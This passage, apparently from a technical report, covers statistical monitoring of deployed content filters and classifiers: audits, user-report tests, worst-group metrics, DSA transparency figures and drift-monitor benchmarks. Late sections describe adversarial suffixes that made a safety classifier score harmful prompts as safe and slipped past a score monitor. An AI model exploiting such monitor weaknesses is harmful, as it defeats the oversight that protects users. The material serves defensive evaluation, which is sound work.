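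They then audited a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a target of 83% agreement, the same version of the bet again detected the failure most often, apart from an auditor who knew the weak categories in advance. The learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being given a list of them.

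The failures in both experiments were fairly large. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and 11 of the 28 note categories were below the target. Finding a small failing subgroup would probably take longer. The experiments also used a minimum share of 5%, which would exclude language D.

A passed audit shows only that the subgroups the auditor examined from case *m* onwards were not all below the target. In the simulations, the auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a failing subgroup, because they never focused on it. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit corresponds to having no failing subgroup only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure whenever one exists.

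If the auditor writes test messages instead of drawing them from live traffic, the result applies to the mix the auditor wrote. A failure found this way is real, but it may affect a smaller share of live traffic than the minimum the auditor set.

### Starting from user reports

User reports need no labels, but reporting habits can distort them, as happened with the appeals in languages A and B. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that uses reports only to check whether each group's share of them is more than β times its share of the population. The betting version works like the bet on the violation rate, except that a report from the group replaces a violation and β times the group's population share replaces the limit. It flags a group when the bet's wealth reaches the number of groups divided by α. In the paper's experiments,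 correcting for the number of groups delayed the first alarm only slightly.

To draw conclusions about harm, the operator has to assume something about how people report. If a group files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the population as a whole, then

group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ β/*b*.

For example, a group that is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.75 and reports harm at most 1.25 times as readily as average has at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm.

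The test can also understate or miss harm. In the appeals example, B accounts for 22% of the messages in the two languages and 36% of the appeals, so it is over-represented among appeals by a factor of 1.6, but its true rate of wrongful blocks is 3.8 times the average for the two. If only 0.3% of wrongly blocked senders in B appealed, instead of 1%, B would be under-represented and the test would miss the harm.

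Dai and colleagues applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, with β = 2 and a 10% chance of any false alarm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for.

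Dai and colleagues also looked for groups whose members were often refused mortgages despite healthy finances. They used data on 183,000 applicants in 2019, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated who would report a refusal. With β = 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who reported. The true rate of such refusals in the flagged groups was about 1.7 times the average. With β = 1.8, the test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports. They recommend starting with a low β and then raising it, and their guarantee still holds when β is raised.

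### CUSUM when the mix of patients changes

Kundu and colleagues used CUSUM to watch for a decline in their mammography model when a group it served poorly became more common. They measured sensitivity, the share of positive images that the model catches, in successive batches:

new sum = min(0, old sum + batch sensitivity − usual sensitivity + *k*).

The allowance *k* keeps small drops from accumulating. The alarm goes off when the sum falls more than four standard deviations below zero.

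They simulated 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms. After batch 100, they raised the share of one group by 30 percentage points. The table shows the results with *k* set to 6 points.

| Group added | Usual share | False alarms | Delay, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients | 0.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Patients aged 80 or over | 4.6% | 4 | 2 |

These delays are short, but the simulated change was enormous. A clinic is unlikely to see a group grow from under 1% of its patients to over 30% between one batch and the next. Kundu and colleagues also chose *k* by trying several values and offer no guarantee on false alarms.

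The chart tracks sensitivity for the whole batch, so it can't show which group caused a drop. It would also miss a decline within a small group. If 2% of the positive images came from one group and the model began to miss all of them, overall sensitivity would fall by at most 2 points, well within the allowance of 6. An operator who wants to protect a small group has to run a separate chart on that group's labels.

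### Cost, speed and strength of claim

The methods differ greatly in what they cost and in what an alarm proves.

| Method | What it costs | Speed in its experiments | What an alarm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group monitor (Behera and Payal) | Trusted labels from every group | 2,500 to 20,000 observations in the four settings it resolved | At least one listed group is over the limit |
| Adaptive audit (Zhou and colleagues) | Labels for chosen cases and a capable auditor | 15 to 25 cases at best | Some subgroup is below the target |
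| User reports (Dai and colleagues) | No labels, but each group's share of users | 61 reports for vaccines, 400 to 640 for mortgages at the lowest β | A group is over-represented among reports |
| Batch CUSUM (Kundu and colleagues) | 1,000 labelled images per batch | 1 to 2 batches | Overall sensitivity has probably fallen |

The speeds aren't directly comparable, because the experiments involved failures of very different sizes. User reports are the easiest evidence to collect but support the weakest claim about harm. An adaptive audit can establish a failure with few labels but is a poor way to show that a model is safe. Only the group monitor can rule out a failure in every group on a list, and it needs the most labels.

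For the filter, the four language tests should come first, and they should use betting instead of the monitor's crude intervals. The operator could give each language 1% of the error budget and split the remaining 1% equally among four adaptive audits a year, at 0.25% each. The threshold for an audit then rises from 20 to 400, which raises the number of cases needed in the example above from 16 to about 33.

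User reports don't need a share of the budget if the operator uses them only to decide where to look next. When reports from one group surge, reviewers can label a new random sample from that group and test whether its violation rate is over the limit. This follow-up test needs a share of the budget, which the operator should set aside at the start of the year.

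## Reporting violations and worst-group performance together

After a month of scoring, the filter's operator has violation counts for every language and week. Most readers want only a few figures, and the choice of figures can determine which of two filters looks safer.

### Five ways to add up violations

For group *g* in week *t*, let v(g, t) be the number of violations and n(g, t) the number of messages screened. L is the limit, here 1%, and a group-week is one group in one week. The operator can calculate:

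total violations = sum of v(g, t) over all groups and weeks

worst-group rate = highest value, over all groups, of (the group's violations in the whole period / its messages in the whole period)

peak rate = highest value of v(g, t) / n(g, t) in any group-week

share above the limit = (group-weeks in which v(g, t) / n(g, t) > L) / (all group-weeks)

excess violations = sum over all group-weeks of max(0, v(g, t) − L × n(g, t)).

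Suppose the operator has to choose between two filters, P and Q, and knows their true rates for four weeks of traffic. P has a violation rate of 0.2% in every language each week, except in week 3, when the harmful messages it lets through in language D make up 8% of that language's traffic. Q has a violation rate of 0.5% in languages A, B and C and 0.9% in D every week. Both wrongly block 1% of the harmless messages in every language. The last column of the table describes a filter that blocks everything.

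| Measure | P | Q | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total violations | 9,560 | 20,320 | 0 |
| Overall violation rate | 0.24% | 0.51% | 0% |
| Worst-group rate | 2.15% | 0.90% | 0% |
| Peak rate | 8.00% | 0.90% | 0% |
| Group-weeks above the limit | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Excess violations | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest false block rate in any language | 1% | 1% | 100% |

P lets through fewer than half as many harmful messages as Q, but Q does better on every measure that separates the groups.

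Only the share above the limit and the excess violations combine both quantities in one figure, and they can rank filters differently. Suppose a third filter matches P in languages A to C but has a rate of 2.15% in D every week. Its total and worst-group rate are the same as P's. It is above the limit in four group-weeks instead of one, but it has only 920 excess violations because it is never far above. The share measures how long a failure lasts, not how severe it is. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for simulating how fair a system stays over time, includes a similar frequency measure as an option.

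Excess violations are probably the best single joint measure, since they count actual harmful messages, and only in groups that are over their limit. But they are zero for any filter within its limits, so they leave out Q's 20,320 violations. A report therefore has to give total violations next to excess violations.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise totals for treating rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. For systems that learn by trial and error, they propose a measure that uses the longest run of unsafe steps. For a filter, the equivalent would be the longest run of weeks above the limit in any language, which is one week for P and four for the third filter.

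### Why the order of the calculation matters

Two people can calculate "average worst-group accuracy" from the same data and get different answers. Suppose two groups swap places between one week and the next:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Group 2 | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Averaging each group over time and then taking the minimum gives 85%, while taking the minimum each week and then averaging gives 75%. The second result can never be higher than the first, because every group scores at least that week's minimum every week.

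Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call an evaluation "timepoint-first" if it combines the groups at each point in time before combining the times. They illustrate why timing matters with 80,000 vaccine doses split between two countries over four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses whether both receive 10,000 a month or country A receives 20,000 a month for the first two months and country B receives the same for the next two. But under the second plan, people in B wait two months for any vaccine.

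However, a timepoint-first score doesn't record which group was worst off each week. Alamdari and colleagues point out that one might want to let a period of unfairness against someone be balanced by a later one in their favour, which requires knowing who was affected. This makes sense for doughnuts, their running example, but less sense for threats, because a good week in language D doesn't undo the harm to someone who received a threat the week before. The operator should therefore report the peak as well as the rate for the whole period.

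Benchmarks don't always use "worst" to mean the same thing. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) has five datasets that change over the years, such as school portraits and news headlines. In its main test, which trains a model once, "worst" means the lowest score at any later time. In its streaming test, the model is retrained at every step, and "worst" means the average of each retrained model's lowest score over the next few steps. If two retrained models had lows of 60% and 90%, the "worst" score would be 75%, even though one model's score fell to 60%.

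A violation rate over several weeks also depends on whether we divide before or after adding up the weeks. Suppose language D has 20,000 messages in each of three weeks, with a violation rate of 0.2%, and only 2,000 messages in the fourth, with a rate of 8%. The average of the weekly rates is 2.15%. Adding up the counts first gives 280 violations in 62,000 messages, or 0.45%. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) recommends adding up first when measuring how fairly a bank approves loans, because otherwise the same approval can count for more at one time than at another. The worst-group rate defined above also adds up first, so it is correct for the average message, and the peak rate shows the bad week.

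Excess violations, as defined, must instead be calculated separately for each group-week. The operator subtracts the allowance and replaces any negative result with zero before adding up. If the operator first pooled all four weeks for language D, P's excess would fall from 1,400 to 920, because the three good weeks would offset part of the bad one. Pooling the languages too would reduce the excess to zero.

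*Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) describes this cancellation in algorithms that make a series of decisions under a constraint. Earlier work had limited only the sum, so very safe steps could offset unsafe ones. Yuan and Lamperski replace negative values with zero and square the rest, which penalises large excesses more heavily. A week at 8% and four weeks at 2.75% both produce 1,400 excess violations in language D, but their squared excesses sum to 49 and 12.25 squared percentage points. Squares are useful for training an algorithm, but I would be inclined to drop them from a public report, since few readers can picture a squared violation.

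### Why false blocks belong in the same report

The filter that blocks everything has a perfect score on all five measures. Its overall false block rate shows the problem, but that rate can miss the same problem in a single language. Suppose a filter blocks every message in language D and treats the other languages normally. D has no violations, and the worst-group rate improves. D's 17,600 harmless messages a week are only 1.8% of all harmless traffic, so the overall false block rate rises by less than two percentage points while the people who write in D can't send anything. The operator therefore has to report false blocks by language and set a limit for them too.

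Accuracy is no substitute for reporting violations and worst-group performance together. In *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, Davenport describes a test for a rare cancer that always answers "no cancer" yet is more accurate than one that finds every case but also flags 2% of healthy people.

### One score, two numbers or a limit

An operator who compares many versions of a filter may want a single score, such as

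score = overall violation rate + *w* × worst-group rate,

where lower is better. This always produces a ranking, and it forces the operator to state how much the worst group counts. The trouble is that the ranking depends on *w*. P wins if *w* is below about 0.22, and Q wins if it is higher. With the peak rate in place of the worst-group rate, the turning point is about 0.04. A score also lets gains in a large group pay for failures in a small one. With *w* = 0.1, a fall of 0.17 points in language A's violation rate would make up for a rise of a whole point in D's.

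Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against combining safety and performance in one score when training systems such as robots. A designer can't work out in advance how large a penalty for unsafe behaviour will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing. They recommend measuring safety separately and setting a threshold for it. Their argument is weaker for finished filters, because the operator can look at the results before choosing, but their objection to mixing two kinds of requirement still applies.

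Reporting the total and the worst-group rate separately avoids having to choose a weight. Readers who disagree about the weight can use the same report, and the operator can discard any filter that does worse than another on both numbers. But the two numbers aren't enough to choose between P and Q, and they are the same for P as for the filter with a steady 2.15% in D.

The remaining option is to set a limit for every group, reject any filter that exceeds it, and rank the rest by total harm. Under the 1% limit, Q passes and P fails. This option suits cases where the operator has already promised to keep a limit, and a filter that exceeds the limit for D is rejected however much it improves in language A.

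Rejecting P in favor of Q spares the readers of language D 1,000 violations over the four weeks but exposes everyone else to 11,760 more. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. If it is a minimum standard that every group is entitled to, the totals shouldn't override it, but if it is a rough target, rejecting P looks unreasonable. A strict limit also treats nearly identical filters differently, since one at 1.01% fails and one at 0.99% passes.

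For a safety filter, applying the limit first and then ranking the filters that meet it seems the best default, provided the operator also investigates why a filter failed. If a faulty update caused P's bad week and the operator can prevent a repeat, P would have only 8,000 violations in four weeks and would easily meet the limit. If no filter meets the limit, the operator can temporarily use the one with the fewest excess violations. Filters that exceed the limit on false blocks should be excluded before any of these steps.

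### A one-page report

In practice the operator has samples, not true rates. Suppose reviewers label 500 randomly drawn messages a week in each language, and the operator has also set a limit of 2% on false blocks. A report for four ordinary weeks could start like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | Weeks 5–8, all labels final |
| Versions | Violation rule 1.0 and filter 3.2 throughout |
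| Total violations | 20,000 of 4,000,000 messages (11,800–28,200) |
| Worst group | Language D, 3.00% (2.13–4.09%) |
| Peak rate | Language D in week 6, 3.8% (1.7–7.1%) |
| Excess violations | 1,600, all in language D (900–2,500) |
| Alarms | D remains over 1%. None in A, B or C, where a rise to 3% would probably have set one off within two weeks |
| Most severe cases | 4 at level 3, described in the incident log |
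| Coming changes | Rule 2.0 will add gambling promotions. Reviewers will score both versions for four weeks |

The results by language follow:

| Language | Labels | Violation rate | Limit 1% | False block rate | Limit 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.40% (0.13–0.91%) | Met | 0.2% (0.0–0.6%) | Met |
| B | 2,000 | 0.50% (0.19–1.05%) | Undecided | 4.0% (3.0–5.2%) | Exceeded |
| C | 2,000 | 0.75% (0.35–1.38%) | Undecided | 0.5% (0.2–1.1%) | Met |
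| D | 2,000 | 3.00% (2.13–4.09%) | Exceeded | 1.1% (0.6–1.9%) | Met |

The violation intervals and the false block intervals each have 98.75% confidence, to allow for the four languages. For Language B, an ordinary 95% interval would run from 0.24% to 0.92%, entirely below the limit, but the wider interval just crosses it. The correct entry is therefore "Undecided", which shows the operator where more labels would help.

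Sampling noise affects some measures more than others. Even if D's true rate stayed at 3% all month, the worst of its four weekly sample rates would be about 3.8%, so the peak in this report is not evidence of a bad week. The interval for the peak is especially wide because it accounts for all 16 group-weeks.

The estimate of excess violations is even more sensitive to sampling error. If language A's true rate were exactly 1%, its true excess would be zero. But some weekly samples of 500 would exceed the limit by chance, and weeks below it would count as zero rather than offsetting them. Scaled up to 700,000 messages, the estimated excess would average about 1,200 violations a week. When samples are small, the operator should therefore calculate the excess from the four-week rate, as was done for the 1,600 in the report, although this can understate a short failure.

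### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

The closest real counterpart comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report on their content moderation every six months. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, and platforms published the first reports that use it in February 2026. Its contents overlap only partly with the one-page report:

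| One-page report | DSA template |
|---|---|
| Overall violation rate | A measure of exposure, such as the share of views that go to prohibited content |
| Violation rate by language | Not requested |
| Errors by language | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation |
| Intervals and label counts | Not requested, though platforms must describe their method |
| Worst week | Not requested |
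| Definition changes | An explanation of any change that affects the figures |

YouTube's Violative View Rate is the kind of exposure measure the template asks for. But the template doesn't ask for exposure by language, so a reader can't combine exposure with recall to find the language with the highest violation rate. The six-month period is also long enough to hide a serious failure. If filter P had its one bad week in those 26 weeks, language D's rate for the whole period would be 0.5%, half the limit.

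The template calls for platforms to describe, where possible, how errors vary between groups such as demographic categories. It also includes precision and recall, an improvement on the law, which mentions only "accuracy" and a possible rate of error. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) had argued that the law's purpose supports reading "accuracy" as precision and recall.

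Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight large platforms. The table gives the overall figures they collected, and the last column is calculated from those figures as explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
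| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None | About 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country | 1% |
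| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | By country | 59% |

The template requires a breakdown by all 24 official EU languages, and only Facebook and Instagram provided it. Trujillo and colleagues list LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language but later criticise it for reporting by country. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it reported by country instead. Country data is a poor way to find a badly served language, because a country's average can hide poor results for a minority language.

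YouTube's system caught fewer than two in every thousand harmful items in user content, yet its accuracy on that content was 98.9%. Recall for ads was almost perfect. Such a large gap in recall may reflect different definitions as much as different performance.

If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of decisions, they determine what share of that set was harmful:

harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision).

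The formula gives about 1% for YouTube's user content and 96% for TikTok. TikTok's figures can't come from a random sample of everything people post unless nearly all of it breaks the rules. They more likely come from content that the system had already flagged or removed, where misses are hard to find. For Snapchat the formula gives 145%, so its three figures can't describe a single set of decisions. They may be averages over several systems or countries. Ranking the platforms by recall would therefore be meaningless. The platforms could have prevented much of the confusion by stating how they drew their samples.

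The counts have problems too. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, so the two sources should roughly agree. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contains 0.17 million. Facebook's figures are much closer, at 171.8 million in its report and 183.9 million in the database. Trujillo and colleagues gave X 1 out of 5 for its database records and 4.67 for its report.

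The volume of moderation decisions is a weak basis for comparing platforms, though the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says the common format makes volumes easy to compare. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta wrongly removed more content. Nobody outside the company can tell how much more, because not everyone appeals.

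Davy calls the accuracy indicators published so far "essentially meaningless". The figures from Snapchat and TikTok support that verdict, although Davy gives the template too little credit. The template names precision, recall and exposure but lacks a common way to measure them.

Platforms handle corrections better. The template's rules allow them to publish revised reports if they mark each version and keep the old ones public for at least five years. On 1 April, Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced a report from 27 February, and the original is still available on the page.

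Missing figures need equally clear marking. An online dashboard by Maynard combines the reports of 33 services, but it treats empty cells as "zero or not applicable" and leaves out the platforms' explanatory notes. A reader could easily mistake a missing result for zero. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a second round of reports from August 2026. These may have fixed some of the defects that Trujillo and colleagues found in the first round.

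### Monitoring duties for AI systems and medical devices

The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many diagnostic models but not ordinary content filters. Recital 74 calls for providers to declare the expected level of performance in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.

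In the United States, Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration's device regulations requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days of learning about them. These reports cover individual events and have no denominator, so they resemble the filter's incident log more than its violation rate. Neither Article 72 nor Part 803 sets a numerical limit for the worst-served group, so a provider that wants one must set its own.

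## Testing the protocol on streams where the answer is known

On live traffic, the operator can't tell whether a silent alarm means the filter is safe or the alarm is broken. So before relying on the protocol, the operator should run all of it, from sampling to the one-page report, on streams with a known violation rate.

### Replaying traffic without a change

False alarms are worth measuring first because they can lead to a worse model as well as wasted time. Teams often retrain a model after an alarm, and *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found in experiments on artificial streams that many false alarms made the retrained model worse in nearly all cases.

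To measure false alarms, the operator takes labelled messages from a period with no known change, draws whole weeks at random and joins them into a simulated year. Drawing single messages instead would break up bursts of violations, which would make the alarms look more reliable than they are.

Past traffic is an easy test for languages A, B and C because their violation rates were below the limit. The hardest case is a rate exactly at the threshold, so the operator should also simulate streams with violation rates of 1% in A, B and C and 4% in D. The 4% figure is the second threshold suggested earlier for detecting whether D gets worse. If the alarms are set to allow one false alarm every two years across the four languages, 100 simulated years should produce at most about 50 false alarms.

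The streams used for this check must be different from those used to set the thresholds. Oda (2026) kept the two separate when comparing drift detectors in *What Changed?*. Oda's re-implementation of one existing monitor raised a false alarm on 2 of 5 fresh streams without a change, at every threshold tried. Oda's own monitor made no errors in 40 runs, but this is still compatible with an error rate of about 9%. As with clean samples, it takes 59 runs without a false alarm to show that fewer than 5% of runs have one.

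### Inserting a fault into one group

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) put known changes into real data. They shuffle the records to remove any changes already there, pick a random starting point and alter the records after it, for instance by giving one class a different label. For a gradual change, the share of altered records rises steadily from zero to one. An alarm is correct if it comes between the start of the change and a set time after the change is complete. Any other alarm is false. They repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of change.

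Their results for 14 detectors show why testing with one type of fault isn't enough. One detector, which used only the inputs, ranked first on all seven datasets when the order of the input features suddenly changed, but its average rank was 13.1 when the labels changed instead.

The filter's operator can insert a fault into language D without writing any artificial messages. In D, 12% of messages are harmful, and the filter misses a quarter of them. If the operator takes a random third of the harmful messages that the filter blocked and records them as allowed, the miss rate rises from 25% to 50% and the violation rate from 3% to 6%. The operator can keep the weeks in their original order, which avoids the main drawback of shuffling.

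Suppose the alarm for D uses restarted bets against the 4% threshold, with a stake of 0.5 and an alarm level of 208,000. The average growth of wealth gives the approximate delays, as in the earlier betting examples, but for the gradual fault it has to be added up week by week.

| Fault in language D | Violation rate | Reviews until alarm | Time at 500 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter suddenly misses 50% of harmful messages | 6% | 2,700 | 5.4 weeks |
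| Filter suddenly misses 75% | 9% | 720 | 1.4 weeks |
| Filter suddenly misses everything | 12% | 420 | 6 days |
| Miss rate rises from 25% to 75% over 8 weeks | 3% to 9% | 3,300 | 6.5 weeks |

In the last row, D's rate passes 4% and becomes harmful after about nine days, so the delay from that point is 5.2 weeks. With this stake, the test can again miss a harmful rate, because wealth tends to shrink whenever the rate is below 4.9%. A rise to 4.5% could go unnoticed for years unless the operator adds a smaller stake.

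The table assumes that labels arrive immediately. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 samples, detection of a real change moved from sample 1,300 to sample 2,300, and a delay of 2,000 samples moved it to sample 3,300. The operator should therefore run the test with the delays that reviewers actually cause.

### Removing labels and group tags

A protocol should also indicate when there is too little information for a verdict. Suppose reviewers draw 2,000 messages from language D, of which 60 are violations, but disagree about 54 of those 60 and never settle them. A report based only on the finished labels would show 6 violations in 1,946 messages, or 0.31%. The upper end of its 98.75% interval would be 0.79%, so the report would list the limit as "Met" for a language with three times the allowed rate of violations.

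If the operator counts every missing label as a possible violation, as with late labels, the violation rate in the sample is between 0.3% and 3.0%, and the entry becomes "Undecided".

Deleting the language tag from all of D's messages tests whether the software groups untagged messages correctly. The report should then show "No data" for D and a new "unknown" group with 20,000 messages a week and a 3% violation rate. If the software assigns the untagged messages to language A instead, A's rate rises only from 0.40% to 0.47%, and the reported worst-group rate falls from 3% to 0.75%.

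A third answer is also useful for comparisons over time. Oda's monitor returns "incomparable" when the new inputs overlap too little with the old ones to show whether the correct labels for similar inputs have changed.

### A test plan for the filter

The operator should write down the pass marks before running any tests. For the filter, they might be:

| Test | Set-up | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
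| Past traffic | 100 replayed years, built from whole weeks | At most 5 alarms |
| Rates at the threshold | 100 simulated years, 1% in A–C and 4% in D | At most 50 alarms |
| Large sudden fault | Filter misses 75% in D, 50 runs | 45 alarms within 3 weeks |
| Small sudden fault | Filter misses 50% in D, 50 runs | 25 alarms within 6 weeks |
| Slow fault | Miss rate in D rises to 75% over 8 weeks, 50 runs | 45 alarms within the 8 weeks |
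| Harmless change | Traffic in D doubles at the same violation rate, 50 runs | At most 2 alarms |
| Missing labels | 90% of the violations in D have no label | "Undecided" for D |
| Missing tags | No message in D has a language tag | "No data" for D, "unknown" over the limit |

The tests in D use the 4% threshold, and their time limits run from the start of the fault, plus the usual labelling delay. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 45 succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

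If the protocol fails, the operator can change it and test it again, but only on new streams. Cerqueira and colleagues keep the test data separate by tuning each detector on all datasets except one and testing it on the one left out.

### The 800-run study of score monitors

The largest recent test of this kind for safety classifiers examined a monitor that needs no labels in use. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the classifier's recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

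D = largest value, over all scores *x*, of |F_recent(*x*) − F_reference(*x*)|,

where F(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. For example, if 5% of the earlier scores were above 0.5 and 30% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25.

Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift with two window lengths, and ran 20 random repetitions of each combination, for a total of 800 runs. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted prompts, most of them harmful. The shifts included rephrased prompts, prompts in Singlish, and prompts with suffixes designed to fool a classifier. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest D value in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

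In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor succeeded: it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. None of the 106 failures was a missed shift. The alarm came too early in 68 runs, and the matching stream also set off an alarm in 45; 7 of these runs had both problems.

The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier built on a large language model, it averaged 70 prompts for rephrased text and 28 for the suffixes. For the smaller DeBERTa, it averaged 28 for rephrased text and 37 for the suffixes. An operator therefore can't use delays measured on another classifier to predict the delay on their own.

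False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, but one of the 50 streams used to set each threshold contained the same prompts as the streams used to check it. A separate test on more varied traffic is more informative. Leong gave DeBERTa 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic. The filter's operator should therefore set thresholds on a normal mix of traffic in all four languages rather than on a tidy test set.

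The delays were also short because every prompt after the starting point was shifted. In a simulation that shifted only some of them, the monitor with a window of 100 detected the shift in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of prompts were shifted. Language D supplies 2% of the filter's traffic, so a single score monitor for all languages would probably miss a shift in D even if every prompt in D shifted.

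### Why a change in scores isn't a loss of accuracy

In Leong's streams, harmless prompts give way to mostly harmful ones. A perfect classifier would score the first kind low and the second high, so its scores would rise sharply and set off the alarm even though it had made no mistakes. Leong states that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy.

One of the five shifts illustrates this by accident. It was supposed to hide harmful passages inside long texts, but the software cut off every text after 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, only the harmless surrounding text remained. The monitor still succeeded in 78% to 95% of these runs, depending on the classifier.

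Accuracy can also fall without much change in the scores. In a smaller experiment, Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had caused DeBERTa to score the prompts as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of them now scored like ordinary harmless traffic.

Like the label-free alarms discussed earlier, a score alarm is therefore a reason to label more messages.

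### Regime-Conditional Verification

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) test both the alarm and the response to it. Their system adds two small models, called probes, to an existing safety classifier. The probes use the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely its decision is to be wrong under the operator's policy. One probe checks "safe" decisions for missed harm, and the other checks "unsafe" decisions for harmless content that was blocked. The system reverses decisions that are probably wrong, and a CUSUM raises an alarm when doubtful decisions become more common.

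To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu simulated attacks on Llama Guard 3. They left ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, out of the probes' training. After 2,000 ordinary items, they raised the share of one of these categories steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items, and repeated this ten times per category. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The median share of attack items when it did so was 11.5%, reached about 7,300 items after the attack began. In 90 replays without an attack, the monitor raised 14 false alarms, a rate of 15.6%, compared with the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu had allowed.

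A score monitor like Leong's did almost as well in the same test. It also detected all 100 attacks, at a median share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms in the 90 replays. The probes' main advantage is that the operator can retrain them after an alarm:

1. Reviewers label 300 new items from traffic with the same mix as when the alarm went off.
2. The operator retrains the probes on these labels.
3. The updated system is scored on another 300 labelled items kept out of the training.
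4. It passes if the share of harmful items caught is at most 5 percentage points lower than before the attack, and the share of harmless items blocked at most 5 points higher.
5. If it fails, the operator adds another 300 labels to the training set, up to 1,200. If it still fails, the classifier itself needs retraining.

The updated system passed in 79 of 100 attacks, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, and the maximum was 1,500. With all the available labels, the system passed in 87 attacks.

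These figures make the repairs look more effective than they were. Among the 79 successful updates, the share of harmful items caught rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The median improvement was 1.4 points. The 5-point tolerance let an update pass without improving anything, and with 300 test items the measured share had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. In one case that had failed, the retrained probes passed on a larger test set of 2,820 items even though the classifier had not been retrained. An operator who copies this loop should use a larger final test and require an improvement.

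Sandoval and Topcu also ran several attacks in a row on the same system. After each repair, they added the attack to what the monitor treated as normal traffic and used the repaired system's results as the standard for the next repair. After four repairs, more than half of one system's "normal" traffic consisted of attack items. Each repair could lose 5 points and still pass, so four repairs could lose 20 points in total. The operator should therefore always compare the system with its original results as well. Two of the five series ended with an attack that raised no alarm, so nobody labelled anything and the harm remained unknown.

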